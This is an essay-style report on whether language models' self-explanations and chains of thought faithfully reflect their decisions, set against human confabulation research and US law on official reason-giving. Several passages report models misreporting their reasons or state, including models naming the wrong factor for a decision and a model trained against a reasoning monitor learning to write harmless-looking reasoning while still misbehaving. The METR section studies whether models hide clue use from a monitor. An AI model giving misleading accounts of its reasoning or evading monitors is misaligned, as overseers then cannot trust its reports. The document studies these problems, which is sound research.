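Models also report on their own condition, such as being uncertain or stuck. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports track anything useful. He had Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, giving a new reason each time. At each step, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7.

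The models could also use a tool that did nothing but was described as resetting their internal state and relieving "processing strain". Right after using it, they rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, though the task was still impossible. Some of that drop might have happened anyway if the models tended to use the tool when their ratings were at their worst. But a tool with a neutral description, which the models could also use when they liked, produced a smaller drop in all four, so the soothing description was enough to produce the effect. Szeider then told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Gemini and Grok still reported relief, while Claude stopped using the tool.

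These reports were poor evidence about the task, but they may not have been false. Szeider compares them to a patient's truthful report of less pain after taking a sugar pill. The description may have changed something inside the model, and the rating may have accurately reflected that change. His experiment held the state of the task fixed but did not measure the state of the model, so it could not test this. Either way, an overseer who reads "I feel more confident now" learns little about whether the work is going better.

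### Explanations that help predict what a model will do

Mayne and colleagues measured what a reader gains from an explanation, rather than looking for omissions, using the prediction test described in the previous section. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The tasks included diagnosing heart disease, predicting whether an employee would quit, and choosing whom a self-driving car should spare.

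Explanations from every model improved predictions on average, closing between 11% and 36.5% of the gap to perfect prediction and raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' errors, which probably left about one prediction in five wrong. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even perfect knowledge of its usual answers would close only 78% of the gap, compared with the 36% that its explanations closed.

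A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it had nothing to do with the model. Anyone who points out that chest pain matters in heart disease says something useful about most competent diagnosticians. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If models have some special access to their own reasoning, their own explanations should work better, and they did:

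| Model family | Gap closed by its own explanations | Gap closed by another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage is small but consistent, and it appeared even when the outside model was the stronger one. A model given only the question and the answer provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. These explanations are useful mostly because they describe what a competent decision-maker would consider, and the models mostly decide competently. The explanations should therefore be least useful when a model decides for an unusual or improper reason, which is often when someone has to answer for the decision.

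The results on moral dilemmas fit that worry, since explanations closed only 6% of the gap there, compared with 43% for diabetes diagnosis. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations that misled all five predictors were less common from the larger models (about 6% to 9%) than from the smallest (up to 15%).

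But social bias does not seem to be the main cause. In the income task, a difference in education or occupation made the explanation more likely to mislead, while a difference in sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. They also warn that the models they tested had no clear incentive to hide anything, and that an average is a poor guide to the worst case.

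### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that an unverified chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They require that each step matter to the answer, that the answer depend on the steps, and that the steps leave out no important cause. They also list sound reasoning as a condition, although they accept that a model may reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

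Their evidence includes the hint tests, the arithmetic case, and errors that models correct without saying so. A model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the next line. The final answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different one. At least a careful reader can spot this kind of failure without access to the model.

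To estimate how many researchers rely on such reasoning, they also had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. It labeled 217 as depending on the reasoning being a true account of what a model computed. Among medical papers, it was 14 of 35. An earlier version of the article, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the total at 244, so the share depends on how one classifies the papers.

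Replies to this argument mostly accept that chains of thought leave things out but deny that this makes them uninformative. Zaman and Srivastava regard many omissions in hint tests as mere incompleteness, and doubt that a network's computation can be translated cleanly into a step-by-step account. The most thorough experimental reply is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model need not write down what it can work out in a single pass through the network, but it has to use the scratchpad for reasoning that takes more steps than one pass allows.

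The hints in Anthropic's tests were of the easy kind. A model can absorb "The correct answer is (A)" at once. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of the harder ones, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and one mentions that adding 4 to its solution gives the target answer. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers picked maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers, so a lucky guess was unlikely.
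2. They measured how well the model could solve each clue without writing anything down. If it gave the right solution at most 1% of the time, the clue counted as one that needed written reasoning.
3. They gave the model a problem with a clue. If it now got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue.
4. They checked whether the reasoning either acknowledged the clue or showed the main steps of working it out.

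METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, it found three in which the model plausibly neither acknowledged the clue nor worked through it in writing. The models often failed to acknowledge the clue explicitly, even when it was hard.

The difference between the two standards matters to anyone who relies on the explanation. METR gives the example of a model that receives the clue "7 + 8 * 2" and writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. It then adds 7 and answers 23. This explanation passes the looser standard because it includes all the steps, but it gives a false source for the numbers. It misleads anyone who needs to know where the numbers came from, though someone checking whether the model cheated can still tell that something is wrong.

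METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning and judge whether the first model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the solutions that used one, and about 99% even for the easiest clues, because a model that reaches the right answer to a hard problem without working it out leaves an obvious gap in its reasoning. It also raised a false alarm on 3.8% of the solutions that used no clue. If one solution in 100 used a clue, only about one alarm in five would be correct. Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their reasoning better, and METR reports that the results held up against modest efforts like these.

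METR's findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. A model has to work out a puzzle in an email in several steps, so those steps appear in its chain of thought, but it can lean slightly towards an applicant because of one sentence without any intermediate steps. A chain of thought can therefore be good evidence about a complicated plan but almost useless for detecting a simple prejudice.

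Barez and colleagues partly accept this, agreeing that chains of thought are useful for monitoring and proposing to judge them task by task. But they add that writing more can help a model even when the words mean nothing. Some models can solve problems they previously failed if they produce filler such as rows of dots, and models that learn from corrupted reasoning can do about as well as those that learn from correct reasoning. Better answers therefore do not by themselves show that the written argument produced them.

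### Training models to name what influenced them

If models learn to explain by imitating human explanations, one remedy is to train them on their own behaviour instead. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues' *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) did this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters each. The researchers inserted either a random word or a biasing remark, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. A faithful explanation should mention the insertion if it changed the answer and leave it out otherwise.

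The score was the correlation between mentions and influence, which is 1 if they always go together and 0 if they are unrelated. Before training it was close to 0, so a mention from these models was almost no evidence of whether the inserted words had mattered.

The researchers first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On questions like those in training, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose to between 0.54 and 0.66. But this training did not carry over to the models' written explanations of their answers, which still tended to say that the insertion had made no difference.

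Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its explanation was right about the insertion's influence. The correlation rose to 0.54 and 0.40 for random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 for biasing remarks. If both kinds of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.66 would mean the explanation was right in 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. The best correlation on a new kind of influence was 0.18, for Llama trained on random words and tested on biasing remarks, and Qwen showed no transfer between kinds. This is a serious limit because in practice nobody knows beforehand which influences to train for. Part of the measured gain may also be an artefact, since the researchers recorded which insertions were influential before training began, and training may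 have shifted the models' decisions closer to those records.

The results depend heavily on what the training rewards. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the explanation with what the model did rather than with what a reader would like to see. They also checked for other shortcuts and found no sign that the models were simply copying the question, although the explanations became shorter.

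### What a reader can rely on at each level

If a model's explanation doesn't mention a factor such as religion, that is weak evidence that the factor had no influence. Only a test with altered inputs can rule the influence out. A factor the model mentions without being asked deserves more weight, at least with larger models, because such explanations help predict their decisions. A factor it mentions because the prompt demanded hidden influences deserves much less weight, as Mehta's false reports show.

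The evidence for self-explanations is strongest when they are used to predict a model's behaviour. If someone has to guess how a recent model will treat a similar case, its explanation is worth reading, provided the task is ordinary and an occasional wrong guess is acceptable. Goose, the pilot who needs to be right 95% of the time, could not use explanations that leave one prediction in five wrong. He would do better to run the model on the new case, if he could.

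A model's account of how it produced an answer should not count as evidence of the mechanism unless someone has checked it against the model's internal computation. A written chain of thought is somewhat better evidence when the model could not do the task without it, because at least some of the written steps were then needed.

It is still difficult to check a large model's explanations by examining its internal workings. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their method did not explain attention, the part of the network that moves information between words, although researchers have since begun to trace that too. When Anthropic published the work, it said that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

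Other methods require less and cover more cases. Wang and colleagues tested five open models with up to 9 billion parameters by removing shared concepts from each model's internal state. The concepts mattered to the answer whether the model had answered directly or reasoned first, and within a family the larger model did better overall. The test used only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed, so the result does not cover cases in which reasoning changed the answer.

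As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still judge that the methods that give fine detail scale poorly, and that less demanding methods give only coarse results or correlations. One alternative is to build models that are easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of the connections in the network to zero. Such models must be much larger than ordinary ones to perform as well, which makes them impractical at the sizes in commercial use. An overseer can therefore usually get a tested account of which inputs mattered to a leading model's decision and how the decision responds to changes, but not a complete account of the steps behind it.

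## People also rationalize: what that does and does not excuse

People misreport their reasons too, as psychologists found decades before anyone tested a language model. Some philosophers conclude that holding machines to a higher standard is unfair.

### Stockings, photographs and a shovel

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a mock consumer survey to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

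In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers suggested the pairs as a cause, about a third agreed, but these admissions were unreliable too. For one word, the number of students who reported an influence was 2.4 times the number the pair had probably affected. The language models that Mehta told to look for hints similarly reported hints that were not there.

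Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their studies therefore show that people can be wrong about their reasons for everyday choices, but not how often this happens. Someone choosing between identical stockings also has no good reason to prefer one pair, whereas an official with a full case file usually has several good reasons for a decision.

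Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to identify individual false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including people who later claimed to have noticed raised the total to at most 26%.

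Most people therefore explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding, so they were probably remembering the face they had chosen. Other reasons were too general to fit one face better than the other. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional whether or not there had been a swap, so an overseer cannot spot a confabulation by how sure the speaker sounds.

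Johansson told The Digest, a research news service of the British Psychological Society, that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results when they swapped jams and teas. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit.

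An experiment that Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux ran in the 1970s shows the cause most clearly. Their patient, known as P.S., had epilepsy, and surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat it. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which did most of the talking, and a snowy scene to the right half, which controlled his left hand. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that gave this answer had never seen the snow. Few people have had this surgery, so the case is weak evidence of how often anyone else confabulates, but it shows how easily part of the brain can produce a sensible reason without access to the real one.

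### When people get their reasons right

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique of the stocking study, argues that sceptics have misread it. The paper distinguishes the process of deciding, which people may be able to introspect on, from the psychological causes of that process, which the shoppers got wrong. This distinction may defend introspection against the sceptics, but it does little for accountability, because someone who relies on a shopper's explanation usually wants to know what made her pick that pair.

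In more recent experiments, Carlson (2023) compared what people said about their social motives with the preferences their choices revealed. The two were strongly correlated, and people described their own motives more accurately than observers could guess them. When the experiments shifted people's preferences, their reports changed to match. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they had cared about others.

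In a student thesis, Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food. After 27 choices between foods that differed in nine respects, only 12.9% of 471 participants correctly named the factor that had mattered most to them, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. The low figure may partly reflect how hard it is to infer anyone's top factor from 27 choices, especially if factors such as sugar and calories tend to go together.

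People can often report a clear, stable motive, but they are much worse at reporting influences that are slight or embarrassing, which are the ones an inquiry into discrimination needs to find.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use the limits of human self-knowledge to question what regulators ask of AI. Their argument has four steps:

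1. Officials and professionals are often wrong about what moved them, and their reasons do not reveal the mental process behind a decision.
2. We accept those reasons anyway, because they contain what people need in order to judge a decision or respond to it.
3. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind.
4. It is therefore unfair to demand a machine's inner workings when nobody demands a person's.

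They give examples from lending and the law. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for precedents that support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. Bonezzi (2022) adds that doctors make diagnoses without explaining how, and reports three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

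Zerilli and colleagues want people to have a right to an explanation. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who decides, so a parole decision needs close review whether a person or a program makes it. One explanation they approve of is a car insurer telling a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night.

That is a behaviour-level claim, and it can be false. If their argument works, it excuses a machine from describing its mechanism, but it does not excuse naming the wrong factor. A letter that gives Dana's income as the reason when her profession made the difference is false, not simplified. In later work, Zerilli proposed that a machine's explanations should predict its decisions at least as well as human explanations predict human decisions. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) looked for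 a study comparing the two but knew of none.

Equal treatment could also mean asking more of people. If a loan officer's reasons are as unreliable as a model's, the bank could test both on matched pairs of applications.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people and machines may be equally opaque but thinks they are opaque in different ways. Human minds work in broadly similar ways and change slowly, so we know roughly which prejudices to look for. AI systems differ from each other, change quickly, and may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to check. This is a good reason to test a new model more thoroughly than a new loan officer. Hill also calls the hidden workings of human minds relatively safe, which is harder to accept given how much harm familiar prejudices do.

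Zerilli and colleagues conceded that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. They saw no similar case for a double standard on transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

### What a judge cannot do and a bank can

Babic and Cohen start from the principle, associated with Kant, that "ought implies can", or that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. They argue that judges often cannot discover their own motivating reasons, so an appeal court takes a judge's written reasons at face value and asks whether they are legitimate. A bank or a university, by contrast, can choose a model whose reasons anyone can read.

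Babic and Cohen give the example of a law school that divides an applicant's LSAT score by 100, adds half her grade average, and admits her if the total is above 3.5. An applicant with a 175 and a 3.4 average gets 1.75 + 1.70 = 3.45, so the school rejects her. The school can use the formula itself to explain the decision, without a second program to infer the reason, and can truthfully tell her that she missed by a small margin and would have got in with the same test score and an average above 3.5.

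Even for people, the principle excuses less than it may seem to. It covers a judge who confabulates but not one who gives a pretext, because the second judge knows the real reason and could state it. (The next section discusses whether the law requires judges to be sincere.) People are also not always as helpless as the principle assumes. Carlson's participants knew a good deal about their motives, and a loan officer who distrusts his own judgement can fill in a score sheet and follow it.

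Excusing the speaker also doesn't protect the listener. If Maverick sincerely but wrongly believes that he slowed down because of the gap, Goose has no grounds to blame him for saying so, but Goose is as likely to crash as if Maverick had lied.

For machines, the reply is strongest when a readable model can do the job. A bank that could have used one cannot claim that faithful reasons were impossible, though a readable model may be less accurate. But a short formula cannot process a medical history or a letter of complaint. For those tasks, the realistic alternative to an opaque model may be a person, who also rationalizes, and Babic and Cohen's argument does not settle which to prefer.

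### How giving a reason can change later decisions

Peters objects to the double standard argument on different grounds. In his view, people who give a reason commit themselves to acting on it, as well as describing their minds. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of work experience, then hires someone with equally little. Her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, as well as revise their view of what she cares about. Because she expects this, she will try to live up to what she said. A reason that was false when she gave it can therefore start to influence her decisions.

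Some of his evidence comes from follow-ups to the card trick. When people chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement, so that some defended the opposite of their own view. The change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

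According to Peters, an AI explainer has no such effect. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a second program attributes the prediction to age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will stay false until a programmer corrects it, because the second program has no influence on the first. People who are used to human reasons may assume that it does and trust the explanation too much.

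Peters claims only that this effect sometimes makes human reasons more trustworthy, and he accepts that weakness of will can get in the way. The effect also has limits that matter for accountability. It influences only later decisions, so it cannot make the stated reason the true one for an applicant the recruiter has already rejected. The recruiter may also keep the old motive alongside the new commitment, and start to insist on experience while still marking down applicants with foreign names.

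His evidence is also weaker for officials than for people choosing faces. He infers that people mostly live up to their reasons because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. But someone has to compare cases to make that accusation, and a refused applicant rarely sees anyone else's file. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who justifies harsh sentences for Black defendants by their lack of remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each judgment looks acceptable on its own, so only someone who reads many of them will see that the stated reason does not constrain the judge's decisions.

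### Can a reason bind a language model?

Peters had in mind a decision-making system with a separate program to explain it. A language model that both decides and explains is different, because a reason it gives can influence what it writes next. If it assesses ten loan applications in one conversation, its reason for refusing the first can affect the other nine. In a new conversation, that reason has no effect unless someone includes it.

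In two cases from the previous section, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave a reason for one decision and went against that reason in a nearly identical case. But neither model could see its earlier reason, so these cases do not show whether it would have followed that reason if it could.

A bank could provide the record by saving the model's reasons, adding the relevant ones to later prompts, and having staff overturn decisions that conflict with those reasons. The bank's procedures would then take the place of the pressure a person feels from colleagues.

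The bank would first have to make each reason precise enough to test. "Insufficient projected income" could fit almost any refusal, but the bank can check a rule like "projected income below four times the yearly repayments", starting with Dana's case. If her projected income is above that threshold, the rule does not support her refusal, and the bank should reconsider it.

The rule must then hold for other people. A dental hygienist with the same income and repayments should be refused too. If the model approves her, its explanation must include a relevant difference, and that difference must count in later cases as well. Otherwise, a new exception could excuse every inconsistent decision.

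Staff also need to look at everyone the reason applies to, including those who got a loan. Suppose 100 freelancers and 100 employees fall below the line, and the model refuses 90 of the freelancers but only 40 of the employees. All 130 refusal letters state a true fact and a permissible reason, but the model uses the rule mostly against freelancers, much as the judge used remorse.

None of this shows whether stating the reason made any difference. To find out, testers should run the same new applications with and without the earlier reason in the prompt, several times each to allow for random variation. If the model refuses 60 of 100 low-income applicants without the reason and 85 with it, the reason has had an effect. As in the card trick, testers can also insert a reason that the model never gave, such as a short time at the current address. If later decisions follow that reason too, the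 model will probably keep to whatever the record contains, and a mistaken first reason could spread to every later case.

A model can follow the income rule and still count profession against applicants who earn enough. Testers therefore need pairs of applicants above the income threshold who differ only in profession.

Tests also need enough cases. A model that broke its rule 5% of the time would still pass 59 independent test cases about 4.8% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Passing all 59 is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Similar evidence for a rate below 1% takes about 299 cases, all passed. Either result applies only to cases like the ones in the test, and only until the developer updates the model.

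Peters points out that an explanation system that fully controlled a black box would make the black box redundant. Likewise, if the bank's rules settle every application, the bank could apply them directly without the language model. Binding the model makes more sense when a rule covers only part of the decision. For example, Dana's application might include a letter about a gap in her earnings, which the model has to interpret before anyone can apply the income rule.

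## Justifying an official decision

Suppose Omar asks the US National Park Service for a permit to sell coffee beside a trail. Rangers can refuse stalls that would get in walkers' way, and one turns Omar down because hundreds of people use the trail every hour. Several people may rely on that reason. A judge may check whether it supports the refusal, the next applicant may look for a quieter trail, and Omar has to decide whether to accept the decision or challenge it.

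In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) explains why judges owe people reasons. People who bring a dispute to court offer arguments and expect the judge to weigh them. If they wanted an arbitrary answer, they could draw lots. Unwilling parties have an even stronger claim to reasons, because the state will enforce the ruling against them. Later litigants have a claim too, because they will be subject to the precedent. Officials also treat people as capable of reasoning when they give them reasons they can understand and dispute. When Ruth Bader Ginsburg was a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, the court promised an immediate decision to parties who would do without a written opinion. She reported that nobody had accepted in her nearly five years there.

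Now suppose the ranger really wanted to protect his brother-in-law's café at the park gate. The false reason would not stop the judge from checking the number of walkers and reading the permit rules. But the next applicant may find a quiet trail and get the same answer, because her stall would also compete with the café. Omar may give up a case he could have won if he had known about the café.

### The case for judging only the reasons

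In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), Mathilde Cohen distinguishes two senses of sincerity. As Babic and Cohen (a different Cohen) summarise her argument, an official is sincere in the internal sense if the stated reason is the one that moved them. In the external sense, the stated reason only has to justify the decision. She thinks the law rarely requires internal sincerity. The ranger would need to believe that the crowded trail justified refusing Omar, but it would not have to be his reason for refusing.

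In *Explanation and justification*, Hadfield makes a similar case about automated decisions and calls for "justifiable AI". A brain scan of a loan officer might show which region was instrumental in refusing a loan. That would be a true cause of the refusal, but neither a good reason nor a bad one. An applicant wants to know whether the lender followed the rules. "It wasn't profitable to lend to you" is an acceptable reason, while the applicant's race, an unpaid bribe or the loan officer's losses at poker are not.

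Hadfield writes that people want to know that a decision "did not turn on illegitimate factors", which is a claim about what caused it. This is a stricter standard than the one Babic and Cohen attribute to her, under which a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the data, whether or not that reason affected the decision. A bank that refused an applicant because of her race would fail Hadfield's standard even if its letter truthfully said that her income was low. Under her approach, the bank need not explain how it weighed the permitted factors, but someone must still show that the forbidden ones made no difference. The letter cannot show this, but a comparison of matched applications might.

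In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue that legal reasons should justify a decision rather than explain the person who made it. They are responding to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argue that administrative law concerns the considerations an official actually took into account, and that opaque AI therefore cannot supply what the law requires. Slosser and Olsen reply that an official acts for an institution, so an official asked for reasons should reconstruct the institution's reasons and leave out their own motives. In their view, an AI system's lack of motives doesn't matter if it can give reasons as good as a human official's. They suggest judging this with something like a Turing test, in which people compare machine and human answers.

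Slosser and Olsen also want institutions to guard against persuasive but false explanations. Their test would not do this, because Omar's letter would read the same whether the ranger was thinking of the trail or the café.

People can rely more safely on a judge's stated reasons where courts follow precedent, because later judges apply the reasons in the published opinion, whatever its author's actual motive. Even if a stated reason misrepresents that motive, people can still use it to predict correctly how courts will decide. Goose had to predict Maverick's next move without this protection, because nothing held Maverick to what he had said.

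### Reasons that bind nobody

Prisoners are in Goose's position if their judge does not have to follow the stated reason next time. In Babic and Cohen's parole example, the court clerk guessed that the judge refused parole because the prisoner lacked a high school equivalency diploma. That may be a good reason, but the judge never adopted it. The prisoner could spend a year earning the diploma and be no more likely to get parole. Babic and Cohen add that campaigners might waste effort attacking the judge's supposed reliance on diplomas, and that defence lawyers would stop believing such explanations once they compared cases.

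They also suggest that the clerk should have said that nobody knows why the judge refused, but that the refusal is defensible on several grounds and a diploma might have improved the prisoner's overall score. This statement gives much the same normative reason without misleading the prisoner about the judge's motive. An AI system's operator could use similar wording when they have a justification for the system's decision but no tested explanation.

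### Sincerity without full candour

Schwartzman argues that judges have a duty to be sincere, which he separates from a duty to be candid. Speakers are sincere if they believe what they say and mean to say it. Candour also requires them to disclose information. He retells a story in which Saint Athanasius, rowing on a river, met his persecutors, who asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed past. Athanasius said nothing he thought false, but he wasn't candid, because he didn't disclose who he was.

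A judge may have good reasons to leave things out too. Suppose one of three judges believes that either of two legal grounds would settle a case, and prefers the one that would extend the law. His colleagues accept only the other, so he writes the court's opinion on that ground and does not mention his preference. Schwartzman thinks the judge has done his duty, because a judge must publish at least one reason he believes is sufficient and must not put forward any he believes are insufficient, but does not have to disclose everything else that seems relevant.

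The philosopher Martin Golding objects that a judge's beliefs are irrelevant, because a decision is justifiable if the reasoning is good. Schwartzman replies that judges are more likely to give sound reasons if they believe the reasons they give, and that nobody can criticise the actual grounds of a decision if the judge hides them. The first reply matters less when readers can check the reasoning themselves, but the second still applies, because a bad ground that stays hidden can affect the outcome of other cases.

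But Schwartzman's formal principle does not require the stated reason to have produced the decision. A judge can satisfy it by starting from a hunch and then finding a precedent that she believes settles the case, or even by confabulating. Schwartzman's view is therefore close to that of Mathilde Cohen, who also expects officials to believe that their reasons justify what they did. Even the ranger might satisfy the principle if he wanted to protect the café but also thought the trail was too crowded. However, Schwartzman adds a duty of honesty, which forbids knowingly misleading people about the decision, and the ranger's letter would breach that duty.

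Critics say that sincerity would split courts into separate opinions and weaken their authority. Schwartzman finds little evidence for this and points out that judges in some countries with stable legal systems routinely write separately. Krotoszynski (2022) later defends candour in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, arguing that legal doctrines limit judges' discretion better when they reflect the judges' sincere reasons. He contrasts such reasons with "makeweights", arguments that judges add to fill out an opinion.

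### What American courts require of agencies

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US courts set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, an agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that is implausible or contradicts the evidence (Ascher and Lewis, *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*). Agencies often fail this test. According to figures in Phillips and Moffa (2026), courts overruled the Environmental Protection Agency in 31% of 93 appeals from 2003 to 2005, and about 45% of a sample of its challenged rules from 1972 to 2022 did not survive.

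Courts also limit the reasons an agency can use to defend a decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers had bought shares in their own company while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other investors because it thought earlier court decisions forbade it. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The commission's lawyers also defended the order on the basis of the commission's expertise, but the Court would not uphold it on a ground the commission itself had not used. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and won in 1947.

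*Chenery* therefore requires the agency itself to have given the reason when it acted. Courts do not normally ask whether that reason actually motivated the official. The parole clerk's explanation would fail both parts of such a rule, because it came after the decision and from someone with no power to decide.

The rule for agencies is stricter than the one for trial judges. An appeals court can usually uphold a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason. But Congress gives agencies choices to make, and a court that accepted a new reason from an agency's lawyers would be making that choice itself.

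*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the ban on late reasons is too strict, because relying on them is sometimes sensible. Courts already get round the ban in such cases, which makes the law confusing. The article quotes Judge Henry Friendly's remark that applying *Chenery* is "perhaps more art than science". Judges invented the rule and the Constitution does not require it, so they could replace it with a more flexible one.

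This criticism is strongest when nobody doubts what the agency will do next. If the trail is obviously too crowded, sending Omar's case back may take up months of both sides' time and end in the same refusal. But a late reason is the easiest kind to make up, and a language model can now write a respectable one for almost any decision in seconds, so a fixed deadline for reasons is more useful now than it was in 1943.

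Courts rarely question officials about their private thoughts, and only with strong evidence of bad faith. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a rare case in which a court rejected the stated reason. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, wanted the 2020 census to ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the records showed that he had wanted the question from the start, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that he had approached the attorney general himself.

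The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support asking the question and that officials may have unstated reasons alongside the ones they give. But it concluded that the Voting Rights Act reason was contrived, and sent the decision back. It could reach that conclusion without knowing Ross's private thoughts because the records showed the order of events. The census went ahead without the question.

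Suppose the trail really is crowded and the rules allow the ranger to refuse Omar for that reason. This table shows how a court would probably respond, depending on where the reason came from.

| Where the reason came from | Did it produce the refusal? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| The ranger was worried about crowding | Yes | The court upholds the refusal |
| The ranger vaguely disliked Omar but sincerely believes he was worried about crowding | No | The court upholds the refusal |
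| The ranger was protecting the café | No | The court upholds the refusal unless strong evidence exposes the pretext |
| The ranger gave another, bad reason, and lawyers mentioned crowding in court | No | The court sends the case back |

American law thus accepts many unfaithful reasons, partly because judges have no practical way to detect them.

### When a language model drafts the reasons

US agencies have begun to use language models for some of this writing. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. It also mentions reports that the Transportation Department planned to write proposed rules with Google's Gemini. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according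 to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. Ascher and Lewis report that DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment.

Since a model's stated reason may not be the one it used, the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, asks how judges can properly review decisions that rely on AI. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to judge the rule as written. If the rule addresses the evidence, the main objections and the alternatives, a court is unlikely to ask what the AI did unless something else makes the court suspicious. This fits *Chenery*, because when officials adopt a model's reasons as their own at the time they act, those become the agency's reasons, regardless of what happened inside the model.

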